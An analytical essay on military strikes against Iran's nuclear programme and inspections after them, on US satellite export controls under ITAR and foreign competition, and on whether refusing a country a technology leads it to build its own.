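Reiter's argument is stronger, mainly because Iraq depended on France for the fuel. The raid closed a route that Iraq would have struggled to use unnoticed, and Iraq then switched to one that no inspector was watching. By August 1990 it had a working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Richard Betts argues in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) that there is no evidence the raid delayed Iraq at all. That may be too strong, but it took the 1991 war and the inspections afterwards to end the programme.

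Unlike Iraq, which in 1981 had one foreign-supplied reactor that it could not replace, Iran could build its own centrifuges. Writing for the Belfer Center in 2011, Braut-Hegghammer said Iran was able to make bomb material but its leaders apparently had not agreed to build a bomb. She warned that an attack might lead them to agree.

### The bombing of June 2025

By the spring of 2025 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days, but it would then have needed months to build even a crude weapon. American intelligence still believed Iran was not building one. Israeli intelligence reportedly thought Iran would need only 15 days to assemble a crude device, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. American and Iranian negotiators had met five times that spring and planned to meet again on 15 June.

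Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States joined on 21 June. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* describes the damage at each site. The underground plant at Natanz held 102 of Iran's 126 cascades. Israel destroyed the power supply and the pilot plant above ground, and the sudden loss of power may have wrecked the centrifuges below. The plant at Fordow had produced 166 of the 185 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent that Iran made in the previous quarter. It lies deep inside a mountain, and Israel had no weapon that could reach it. The United States dropped 12 of its largest conventional bombs there. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought the vibration alone had probably destroyed the centrifuges.

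At Isfahan, Israel bombed the buildings where Iran made uranium gas and where it had installed equipment to turn uranium into metal but never used it. Iran also stored enriched uranium there in tunnels too deep for even the largest American bombs to reach, so the United States fired missiles at the entrances. Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, including Abbasi. That was nearly three times as many as assassins had killed between 2010 and 2020.

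Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the conflict. It also fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, after warning the United States. A ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days.

### How long was the delay?

President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. Within days, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought the strikes had set it back only a few months. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects most of the other official estimates. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the delay was "probably closer to two years" than to one (Al-Monitor, 2025).

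| Who made the estimate | Delay or time needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, in a leaked early report | A few months | The whole programme, with low confidence |
| Grossi, IAEA | Months | Restarting some enrichment |
| Pentagon | One to two years | The whole programme |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | Years | Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Building a weapon, if Iran cannot reach its nuclear material |
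| CSIS, if Iran kept its 60 percent uranium | 1–3 months | Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |
| CSIS, if Iran lost it | At least 6–12 months | Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |

People disagree largely because they are measuring different things. Gabbard may well have been right that Iran would need years to rebuild all three sites, but Iran does not need all three to make a bomb. Uranium at 60 percent has already had nearly all the enrichment a bomb requires. A small number of advanced centrifuges in an ordinary-looking building could finish the enrichment, and Iran probably has some centrifuges that inspectors never counted.

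Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, offered another reason for confidence. He argued that Iran could not build a bomb without the destroyed plant at Isfahan, because it would have to turn its uranium gas into metal. The Arms Control Association thinks he exaggerated. Iran had already made small amounts of uranium metal in a laboratory and could probably do so again.

The CSIS figures are the most useful because they show how much the delay depends on whether Iran kept its uranium. Before the attack, Iran needed a week or two at most to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The bombing added perhaps one to three months if Iran kept its stock, and at least six months, perhaps more than a year, if it did not. Building the weapon would take more time in either case, and the deaths of so many scientists may have slowed that work too. The available evidence indicates a real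 delay, but the claim that it was many years can hold only if Iran lost the uranium, which nobody has been able to find.

Iran had told the IAEA on the first day of the attack that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi took this to mean that Iran had moved some of the material. The uranium was in small canisters that would have been easy to transport.

### A second war

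An Iranian law that took effect at the start of July 2025 suspended cooperation with the IAEA until Iran received guarantees for the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that nuclear sites were among the places hit. The heaviest fighting ended in April.

Trump has said the second war was meant to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. That is hard to reconcile with his claim to have obliterated the programme eight months earlier. Whatever delay the first bombing achieved, the governments involved did not use it to reach a settlement.

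The United States and Iran came close to a deal in June 2026, when they signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi then expected his inspectors to return, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The inspectors did not return, and in November Trump suggested that a deal was unnecessary.

Outsiders no longer know where much of Iran's uranium is. As of its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not locate 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium were missing from the agency's accounts, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this material.

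Iran also has an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about the new plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel attacked that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) explains that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any uranium. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels that the United States tried to seal.

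### Why Iran keeps the inspectors out

Iran has given several reasons for resisting inspections. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, argued on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Earlier that month Iran argued that it was not legally obliged to accept full monitoring under threat of attack. Its diplomats in Vienna have also warned that inspectors' findings could help the United States and Israel choose targets. According to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, in the newsletter Savage Minds, Iran will not negotiate over its nuclear programme until the war has formally ended, and it wants an end to the American naval blockade, reparations and the release of its frozen assets.

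The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". In a joint statement quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), they said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) adds that no clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suspends inspections until the IAEA makes a political statement. It also argues that openness would be Iran's best protection against attack.

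Iran has the weaker legal case, but its fear that inspections would expose targets is at least partly real. The United States and Israel already know where Natanz and Fordow are, though they apparently do not know where the uranium is, and inspectors would have to find out. The State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which cannot have made Iranian officials more willing to let foreigners look for the uranium. Openness did not protect Iran from attack in June 2025, when inspectors were visiting its nuclear sites almost every day.

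Iran could have made weapons-grade uranium quickly, but those visits meant that inspectors would probably have noticed. Iran would still have needed months to build a weapon, which would have given other governments time to respond. Iran now has far fewer working centrifuges and would probably need longer to make a bomb, but it might get much further before anyone found out.

Spies and satellites can partly replace inspectors. By June 2025 Israeli intelligence had penetrated Iran deeply enough to find the scientists it wanted to kill. In October 2025 Grossi told the Associated Press that Iran did not appear to be enriching uranium, although his agency had noticed renewed movement at Iranian nuclear sites. His assessment is reassuring about the large plants, where satellites would show any rebuilding, but much less so about a small underground plant.

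If Iran's leaders never meant to build a nuclear weapon, the bombing destroyed capacity they would not have used for one and left everyone less certain of their intentions. If they were about to build one, the bombing may have delayed them, but neither the United States nor Israel published evidence that Iran had decided to do so. In either case, the loss of inspections makes another attack more likely, because a government that cannot check whether Iran is rebuilding may bomb on suspicion.

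## Did US satellite export rules create foreign competitors?

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket tipped over just after lift-off and crashed into a hillside 22 seconds later, destroying a nearby village. China reported six deaths, but other estimates reach about 100. The rocket carried Intelsat 708, a communications satellite made by the American company Loral. What Loral's engineers did after the crash helped persuade Congress to put every commercial satellite on the same export list as weapons. Congress wanted to keep technology from China, but much of the burden fell on customers in Europe and Canada.

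### From Intelsat 708 to the 1999 rules

Chinese rockets had now failed three times in 38 months with American-built satellites on board. Before covering more launches, insurers wanted outside experts to check the Chinese investigation. A Loral executive chaired the review, and engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker, took part. The Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the rocket's guidance unit. The reviewers thought this did not explain the flight data and suggested two other places to look. Chinese engineers ran more tests, dropped their first explanation and found the fault in one of those places.

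The reviewers sent their roughly 200-page report to Beijing in May 1996 without an export licence. A Defense Department analyst found out from a trade newspaper. American officials worried that the advice would improve China's ballistic missiles as well as its space rockets. In 1998 a review by several US agencies concluded that the report might have helped China find the fault sooner. The agencies worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western experts diagnose failures, which could make all their rockets and missiles more reliable. But they thought China was unlikely to use this guidance system in future long-range missiles, so any military benefit was probably indirect.

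A House committee under Christopher Cox investigated this and other transfers of technology to China. Congress changed the law in October 1998, after newspapers reported a criminal investigation of Loral and Hughes. Many accounts say that the committee's findings, known as the Cox Report, caused the change, but the public version did not come out until May 1999. The new law, which took effect on 15 March 1999, moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's control list to the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

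Some members of Congress blamed the Commerce Department's looser rules for the breach, but Loral had exported Intelsat 708 under State Department licences. Helping to fix a rocket also required State's permission, whichever department controlled the satellite. The case against Commerce was stronger in an earlier incident. After a Chinese launch failure in 1995, a Commerce official let Hughes give China information about the rocket's nose cone without consulting State or Defense, according to the U.S. House Select Committee. Enforcing the existing rules on rockets might have prevented both breaches. Loral, Lockheed Martin and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, eventually agreed to pay $65 million in fines, according to Mahon's *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2008).

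### What an allied buyer faced

After 1999, an American manufacturer selling a satellite to a Canadian company needed approval to discuss the satellite's technical performance with the customer, brief the insurers (who were mostly in London), ship the satellite to a foreign launch site, and help the ground staff fly it. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* describes these steps and adds that the sale also went to Congress. Under ITAR, an American engineer who shows technical data to a Canadian colleague has exported it, even if both are in California.

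European manufacturers needed American permission too, because a single American part brought a whole satellite under ITAR. Allies had resented similar American claims over their companies' goods under CoCom.

The State Department refused fewer than 1 percent of the space industry's ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006, according to the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a joint study by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Commerce Department. But permission to give technical help took more than three months on average. Mahon counted about 85 people at the State Department handling some 80,000 applications a year for all kinds of military goods. A large communications satellite cost $200 million or more and earned nothing until it was in orbit, so an unpredictable delay could matter more to a buyer than a somewhat higher price.

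In 2003 the operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin. Telesat of Canada also turned to Astrium. The Space Review attributes both decisions mainly to the export rules.

### The ITAR-free satellite

In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space adopted a policy of building communications satellites without parts covered by ITAR. Customers could then launch them on Chinese rockets, which the United States no longer allowed for satellites with American parts. The first flew from China on 12 April 2005, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. One Chinese bid was as much as 40 percent below Western prices. Alcatel's market share roughly doubled, from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, though the policy began only in 2002.

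Astrium chose not to follow. Colin Paynter, its head of strategy, told Via Satellite in 2011 that ITAR-free products were "a niche" and that giving up American parts would mean lower quality.

Alcatel's space business became part of Thales Alenia Space, which had dropped its ITAR-free satellites by 2013. A State Department investigation found that its main model, the Spacebus 4000, had contained controlled American parts all along. Several suppliers had sold parts without the necessary licences, including Aeroflex, a New York electronics company, which paid a fine. In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, a paper for the Washington research group CSIS, Hoffner (2020) treats this as evidence against the usual story that American rules created an independent competitor. That is fair, but the case also reflects badly on the controls, because satellites with controlled parts went to China for launch and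 nobody in Washington stopped them.

### How far did the American share fall?

The most quoted figure is that American companies' share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) attributes this figure to the 2007 Air Force study, but that study gives 42 percent, for 2002–06. Both figures include revenue from government satellites.

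Other figures measure different things. SatNews (2009) reported that the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, told Congress that the American share of the export market had fallen from about 70 percent to 25. This excludes sales to American customers. Issue Number One (2012) repeated a similar figure, a fall from 75 to 25 percent, but applied it to "all satellite sales". Flight International reported the share of orders for communications satellites in a single year.

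| Source | Earlier US share | Later US share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Revenue from all satellites, including government ones |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Commercial communications satellites launched |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | The same, but only those in geostationary orbit |
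| The Space Review | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (by about 2005) | Commercial communications satellites, unit not stated |
| Flight International | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) | Orders for communications satellites |
| SatNews | About 70% (1995) | 25% (2005) | The export market |

Counting every satellite launched exaggerates the fall in the American share. In the late 1990s American companies built dozens of small satellites for networks in low orbit, such as Iridium, which launched 88 between 1997 and 1999. Those launches raised the American share before the rules changed, and they were largely over by 2002. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are a better test because they are large and expensive, and many foreign operators buy them. The American share of these fell by only 10 percentage points.

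The collapse in 2000 also involved so few sales that a handful of orders could change the percentage a great deal. American companies won 13 orders that year and European companies won 16. At their usual 75 percent share, the Americans would have won about 22, roughly nine more than they did. Clayton Mowry of the Satellite Industry Association had reported an even lower American share, 38 percent, for the first seven months of the year (Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*).

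### Was ITAR to blame?

CSIS had itself argued in 2006 that export controls had reduced American companies' market share, according to Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006). Hoffner disagrees, pointing out that most studies stop before about 2009, when the American share was already recovering. By 2013 it had reached 69 percent, although satellites were still under ITAR. This counts against the view that the rules did permanent damage, but the figure includes satellites for the US government, which buys American anyway, so it does not show that foreign customers had come back.

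Hoffner also notes that satellites had been under ITAR for most of the period before 1999, so the contrast between before and after 1999 is partly false. However, ITAR was looser in practice during the earlier period. China launched nine ITAR-controlled satellites under presidential waivers before jurisdiction moved to the Commerce Department in 1996.

His point about timing is more damaging. Manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, usually two or three years after the order, so most satellites launched in 1999–2001 were already on order when the law took effect. Yet the American share of revenue had dropped to 52 percent in those years, about half of the total fall from 63 to 42 percent. ITAR can hardly have caused much of that early decline.

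The telecommunications slump came next. Iridium and Globalstar, two American satellite phone companies, went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its planned network. American manufacturers had dominated this business, so they had the most to lose. But the slump does not explain why foreign manufacturers grew. Worldwide revenue averaged a little over $10 billion a year in both 1996–98 and 2002–06. Over the same span, average American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion, so foreign revenue must have risen from just under $4 billion to about $6 billion. Some of the increase may have come from foreign governments buying from their own industries.

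European governments had wanted their own space industry long before 1999. They developed the Ariane rocket in the 1970s partly because the United States had put conditions on launching a Franco-German communications satellite. They also supported their manufacturers for the sake of jobs and defence, and ITAR gave them another reason to do so. The European Space Agency studied the effect of the rules for a year. A star tracker, which uses the stars to work out which way a satellite is pointing, was then redesigned to replace its American components.

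Exchange rates fit the pattern well. The euro fell to about 83 American cents in October 2000, which made European satellites cheap just when American companies were losing orders. By the end of 2004 it had risen above $1.30, and satellites ordered at that exchange rate would have launched around 2007, shortly before the American recovery. The timing does not prove that currency was the main cause, but exchange rates explain the recovery better than ITAR does, since the rules had barely changed.

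American companies probably lost some important contracts because of the export rules, especially in China, but most of the fall in their market share had other causes. The rules did not create Alcatel or Astrium, which were already serious competitors, but helped both companies win customers.

### What the companies reported

The evidence that the rules created new competitors is stronger for parts than for whole satellites. The Commerce Department's 2014 study surveyed 3,780 organisations, of which 995 had exported space products or services under the controls. Of the respondents, 257 thought the rules had led foreigners to avoid American products or design them out, and 128 thought they had helped create foreign competitors. One company said that European customers would ask local suppliers to design something similar to its products, and that those suppliers then competed with it in the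 United States as well.

Some companies gave up sales they might have been allowed to make. One turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it could not tell whether the rules covered them. Another described itself as "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. Small companies suffered most, spending nearly eight times as large a share of their foreign sales on compliance as the major firms did.

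These companies disliked the rules and hoped to change them, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The 2014 survey also listed eight kinds of harm for them to choose from, with no matching list of benefits. Some respondents confused ITAR with the Commerce Department's own rules. The estimates of lost sales are therefore rough, but fairly modest. Companies in the 2007 study reported losing $2.35 billion over four years, which Hoffner puts at about 17 percent of their foreign sales but only 1 percent of their total revenue. The later survey estimated losses of between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012.

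The 2007 survey also contains evidence against the companies' own complaint. When they could write in a reason for foreign competitors' success, they most often wrote that Europeans preferred to buy European. Some of that preference was a reaction to ITAR, but some would have existed anyway.

### What security did the rules buy?

The rules came after Loral and Hughes had already given China their advice. Long March rockets had become much more reliable by the end of 1996, and for almost 15 years after that they flew without an outright launch failure, though in 2009 one left an Indonesian satellite in too low an orbit. The rules did keep American engineers from giving China more such help, but European companies could still work with Chinese launch crews, as Alcatel did.

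The ban on launching American parts hurt China's launch business more clearly. Most commercial satellites contained some, so China had to look for customers among smaller operators in Asia, Africa and South America. It lost money and foreign contacts, but the Chinese government could pay for rockets without commercial customers. China launched 68 rockets in 2024, according to New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap*.

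The effect on Chinese satellites is harder to judge. Chinese operators stopped buying American satellites and ordered from Europe and Israel, while the government developed a large communications satellite of its own, the DFH-4. China sold versions to Nigeria and Venezuela. The first DFH-4 failed soon after its launch in 2006, and Nigeria's failed in 2008, so losing access to American suppliers may have delayed China's progress. New designs often have such problems, though, and nobody has published a convincing estimate of the delay.

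The United States also gave up a way to influence China. Mahon writes that the agreements allowing China and Russia to launch American satellites had helped Washington get both countries to promise not to spread weapons technology. After 1999, American officials could no longer offer China launch contracts in exchange for limits on its missile sales.

In 2011 the Defense and State departments told Congress that communications satellites could come off the Munitions List, under certain conditions, without threatening national security. This suggests that the controls covered much equipment with little military value, though it does not prove that they had never slowed China. David Garner, a retired Air Force colonel who had helped write the satellite rules, said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had never meant to put almost every satellite part on the list.

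### The reforms of 2014 and 2024

In early 2013 Congress let the president change the list, and the new rules took effect in November 2014. Commercial communications satellites and most of their parts returned to Commerce Department control. Military satellites and sixteen especially sensitive technologies stayed under ITAR. Companies could now export many items to NATO members and other close allies without individual licences.

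The reform did not reopen trade with China. Exporters still could not sell China American satellites or parts, or foreign satellites containing any American part. Congress could have distinguished between China and the allies in 1998, which would have spared the allies most of the trouble. Market share after 2014 is a poor measure of whether the reform worked, because SpaceX soon began building thousands of satellites for its own Starlink network.

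In October 2024 the Commerce Department removed licence requirements for exporting some observation and servicing spacecraft to Australia, Britain and Canada. It also eased the rules on less sensitive parts for more than 40 countries. The State Department proposed taking more items off the Munitions List. New Space Economy calls the Commerce Department's interim rule the most significant export control reform in a decade.

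In March 2025 the United States temporarily stopped sending weapons and intelligence to Ukraine, and European politicians asked whether it might one day withhold parts or software for weapons Europe had bought, a more serious problem than paperwork. That May the European Union set up a €150 billion loan programme for arms purchases. Under its rules, at least 65 percent of the value of a product's components must come from the EU, Ukraine or a few associated countries. For the most complex weapons, the manufacturer must also be able to change the design without permission from a country outside that group.

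This makes ITAR-free production more attractive, but not every European purchase is a reaction to American controls. When Denmark chose a Franco-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot in September 2025, officials cited price and delivery times. Replacing American parts in existing weapons will take years. Sweden's Gripen fighter, for example, has an American engine, so the US government can still block its export.

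## When does a country that is refused a technology build its own?

Some European satellite makers chose to do without American parts they could have bought, but France, India and China were refused technology they wanted. The United States refused France large computers for its nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1960s and refused India a Cray supercomputer in the late 1980s. In 1993 it persuaded Russia not to teach India how to make a rocket engine, and in 2015 it stopped Intel from selling China processors for a supercomputer. All three countries later built products of their own, but in each case they had already begun related work before the refusal, and the new product did not always replace what the country had lost. These cases are therefore weaker evidence that denial creates competitors than critics of export controls often suggest.

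### French computers and the hydrogen bomb

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) made it US policy to oppose nuclear forces outside NATO's control, including a French one. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, took this to mean denying France anything that would significantly help it build such a force. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, he explained that he would still send France 63 kilograms of uranium-235, though he was less sure about two computers. Refusing the uranium would cause the French only minor technical inconvenience, and they could accuse the United States of breaking a 1959 agreement.

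The French atomic energy commission wanted a CDC 6600, the fastest computer of its day, made by the American company Control Data. Washington refused a licence in May 1965 (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013, *Les supercalculateurs*), although some accounts date the refusal a year later. In October 1966 the two governments reached a compromise that let the commission's civilian side, but not its weapons side, buy large American computers. The civilian side got its 6600 a year later. By 1969 France had more large computers than any other country except the United States.

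The weapons designers already had a powerful American computer, an IBM Stretch. Billaud and Journé (2008) recall in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* that in June 1965 the head of the fusion group wanted all the computing power at their laboratory in Limeil, near Paris, for a new simulation program. Pierre Billaud, who ran the laboratory until 1966, refused because it had other work to do and because he thought the designers were short of ideas for the bomb rather than computing power. Late in 1965 he concluded that a bomb had to compress its fusion fuel before heating it, but he could not convince his colleagues. The defence ministry had also declined for years to pay for hydrogen bomb research. In April 1967 the physicist Michel Carayol worked out that X-rays from a fission bomb could compress the fuel, and France tested a hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968.

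Billaud had a motive to blame the ministry, since his superiors removed him under political pressure. But he had no obvious reason to play down the American embargo, which would have made a convenient excuse. A faster computer might have helped his colleagues test their ideas sooner, but the embargo probably didn't cause much of the delay.

The French government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry, in July 1966. The American refusal strengthened the case for it, but French officials were already writing reports on the industry's weakness in 1965. The American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964, and this worried them at least as much as the refusal.

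France's Plan Calcul created a company, CII, to make mid-range computers, mainly for business. The plan's proposals for a very large machine stayed vague, and it did not produce a French equivalent of the CDC 6600. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, concludes that the government had hoped to start an ordinary industry but became its funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1976 CII merged with Honeywell-Bull, which was partly American-owned.

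Meanwhile France's weapons laboratory was trying to buy another American computer, the CDC 7600. In 1975 two officials, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, reported in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that US government departments were still holding up the sale under the rules of the 1960s. The following year Henry Kissinger recommended an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that a refusal might slow France's nuclear forces but would not stop them, and that the French might manage by combining several smaller American computers they already owned. He also hoped the sale would make France more helpful on nuclear export rules, though Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had doubted that one computer would gain much in return.

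### India's Cray and the PARAM

India wanted a Cray X-MP supercomputer for weather forecasting. The United States refused to sell the two-processor model but offered a single-processor one, a minister told the upper house of India's parliament (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). The Americans attached strict conditions and kept the machine under their own security until 1994. Indian engineers reportedly tried to use it for work on a combat aircraft and missiles, but were turned away.

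A second sale fell through. Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years about how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons. India withdrew in December 1992. By then the design was so old that Cray could not find another buyer and used the computer to test spare parts, according to Auerbach's *Delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (1993).

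By then, India had built a supercomputer called PARAM. The government set up an organisation called C-DAC in August 1988 and gave it three years and about $12 million. Patnaik writes in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* that delays in getting the first Cray were a major reason for this decision, along with confidence that Indian engineers could do the job. Other Indian laboratories had started similar projects around 1986, before the US government had settled the terms of the Cray sale.

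A Cray relied on a few very fast, specially designed processors. C-DAC instead divided each problem among as many as 256 small processors, which it bought from the British company Inmos. C-DAC finished the full machine, the PARAM, on time in August 1991. In theory it could do a billion calculations a second, but in practice it did 100 to 200 million, because processors that share a problem spend much of their time waiting for one another.

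Some of the claims made for India's PARAM supercomputer are hard to accept at face value. Auerbach reported in 1993 that the newest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray intended for Bangalore, and that PARAMs cost only about $350,000. The comparison probably used theoretical speeds. An engineer who helped move weather programs from the Cray to PARAM said the results were inexact and the performance unstable, though by then he worked for Cray's parent company, and the director of C-DAC, which built PARAM, disputed his account. But India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computer, also wanted a Cray. Its computing chief explained that its own machines would have to be modified for the high-speed work it planned.

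According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram 1996), C-DAC had sold 30 PARAM machines by October 1996, four of them abroad. Auerbach had listed at least five foreign buyers three years earlier, so the export figures are uncertain. C-DAC still builds supercomputers, mostly for Indian public institutions, and has used Intel and Nvidia processors in many of them.

Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation, thought the episode vindicated American policy, because a supplier need not sell a rival something better than the rival can make itself. That is a fair point about the computer's power, but the United States had been able to watch how India used the first Cray and could not do the same with PARAM.

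### Why the computer limits kept rising

PARAM's design was a problem for export controls everywhere, because anyone who could buy enough ordinary processors could try to build a similar machine. Until the late 1980s, supercomputers were fairly easy to control because they were large, few companies made them, and buyers needed the maker's help to keep them running. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 on safeguards for exporting them.

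Officials then had to define a supercomputer, and they settled on a measure called MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes how the limit, which was 195 MTOPS by the early 1990s, covered ordinary office workstations by 1993. The Clinton administration raised it to 2,000. If processors double in speed every 18 months, a tenfold increase should last about five years. But by late 1995, two years later, officials regarded computers of 3,000 to 5,000 MTOPS as mid-range.

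Faster processors were only part of the reason. Buyers could also connect several smaller machines. Suppose a government allows the free sale of computers below 2,000 MTOPS. A buyer can order five machines of 450 MTOPS each and connect them, for a theoretical total of 2,250. The connected machines do well on a job that splits into independent pieces, such as testing many versions of a design, but much worse on one whose parts constantly affect each other. A limit based on theoretical speed could not account for this difference.

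American companies also complained that they were losing customers to firms in Taiwan and South Korea, which were outside CoCom. Keeping the old limit would therefore have cost them sales without keeping workstations from anyone. But critics of the looser rules gained evidence in 1997, when American computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and in Chinese research centres with possible military links. Congress tightened the rules that November.

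The limits soon rose again. In 1999 Apple's latest desktop computer was powerful enough to fall under the controls, and a television advertisement showed it surrounded by tanks. By January 2002 American companies could sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to China, India and Russia without individual licences. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington research organisation, argues that the controls failed and encouraged China to build its own chip industry. The second claim is weaker, since China had wanted a chip industry for decades.

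### The Russian rocket engine

India could not assemble a rocket engine from parts on the open market. In 1991 its space agency agreed to buy cryogenic engines and the technology to make them from the Russian agency Glavkosmos. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which lets a rocket carry heavier satellites to high orbits. The United States argued that the deal broke the Missile Technology Control Regime and imposed sanctions on both agencies in 1992. In July 1993 Russia, which wanted American cooperation in space, agreed to supply finished engine stages but not the technology.

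The missile argument was weak. Liquid hydrogen has to be kept at about minus 253 degrees Celsius, so it is a poor fuel for a weapon that must be ready to launch at short notice. India had already flown its Agni missile in 1989, using a solid-fuel stage from an earlier satellite launcher.

India began developing its own cryogenic engine in 1994, after smaller studies in the 1980s. The engine's first flight failed in April 2010, and its second succeeded on 5 January 2014. The loss of Russian teaching cannot explain all of the twenty years this took. In late 1994 police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who was leading the cryogenic work, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. India also had seven Russian stages to use in the meantime, which made its own engine less urgent.

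The first Indian engine closely followed the Russian design and did much the same job. A larger engine of a different design first reached orbit in 2017, and in 2022 and 2023 it helped launch 72 satellites for the British-based company OneWeb. India thus became a commercial competitor, but this took about thirty years from the Russian deal.

### Intel and the Chinese supercomputers

In 2015 China had the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors. Its owners planned to upgrade it with newer ones, but the US government refused Intel an export licence because it believed Chinese supercomputers were being used for work related to nuclear weapons. In June 2016 a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. It used Chinese-designed processors and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the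 ranking's test.

The refusal cannot have produced TaihuLight in little more than a year. Its designers had been developing their own processors since the 2000s and had built a smaller supercomputer with them in 2011. Tianhe-2, the machine that was denied new Intel chips, is a better measure of the refusal's effect. It appeared in the ranking with Chinese accelerator chips in June 2018, about three years after its planned upgrade, and it still used its old Intel main processors.

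TaihuLight was also less impressive than its Top500 ranking, which is based on a test of arithmetic speed. It was slower than Tianhe-2 on another test that depends more on moving data through memory. Researchers still used it for scientific work, including a prize-winning simulation of the atmosphere. Its processors did not become a commercial rival to Intel's, which powered most of the other Chinese machines in the 2016 ranking.

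### What studies of companies have found

Individual cases cannot show what usually happens after a refusal. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when the US government put Chinese organisations on its export control lists. The main list is the Entity List, whose members generally cannot buy controlled American goods without a licence. The study matched 92 listed Chinese organisations with their suppliers and compared affected firms with similar ones over the three years before and after a listing.

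The listed Chinese companies ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed more with Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Suppliers in other countries, especially American allies, also earned more after their Chinese customers were listed. For example, Chinese firms bought more chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands restricted those sales too.

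American suppliers did not find new customers to make up for the loss. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent relative to similar firms and their employment by 6.6 percent. They also became more cautious than the law required, ending 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers who were not on the lists and forming about 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones in China. Their share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent in the 20 days after a listing, a loss of about $130 billion in market value across 156 suppliers.

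That figure is a short-term market reaction, and some of the firms may have recovered later. The estimates for revenue and jobs may also be somewhat high. Washington sometimes listed the same Chinese customer several times under different names, and the researchers left out 17 cases in which a later listing hurt the American supplier's share price more than the first. They report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

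The study is good evidence that Chinese companies changed suppliers, but it does not show that the new products were as good. Its main tests also do not cover research spending. The American firms did not significantly reduce their investment in buildings and equipment, which is weak evidence against the fear that losing Chinese sales will ruin their ability to innovate.

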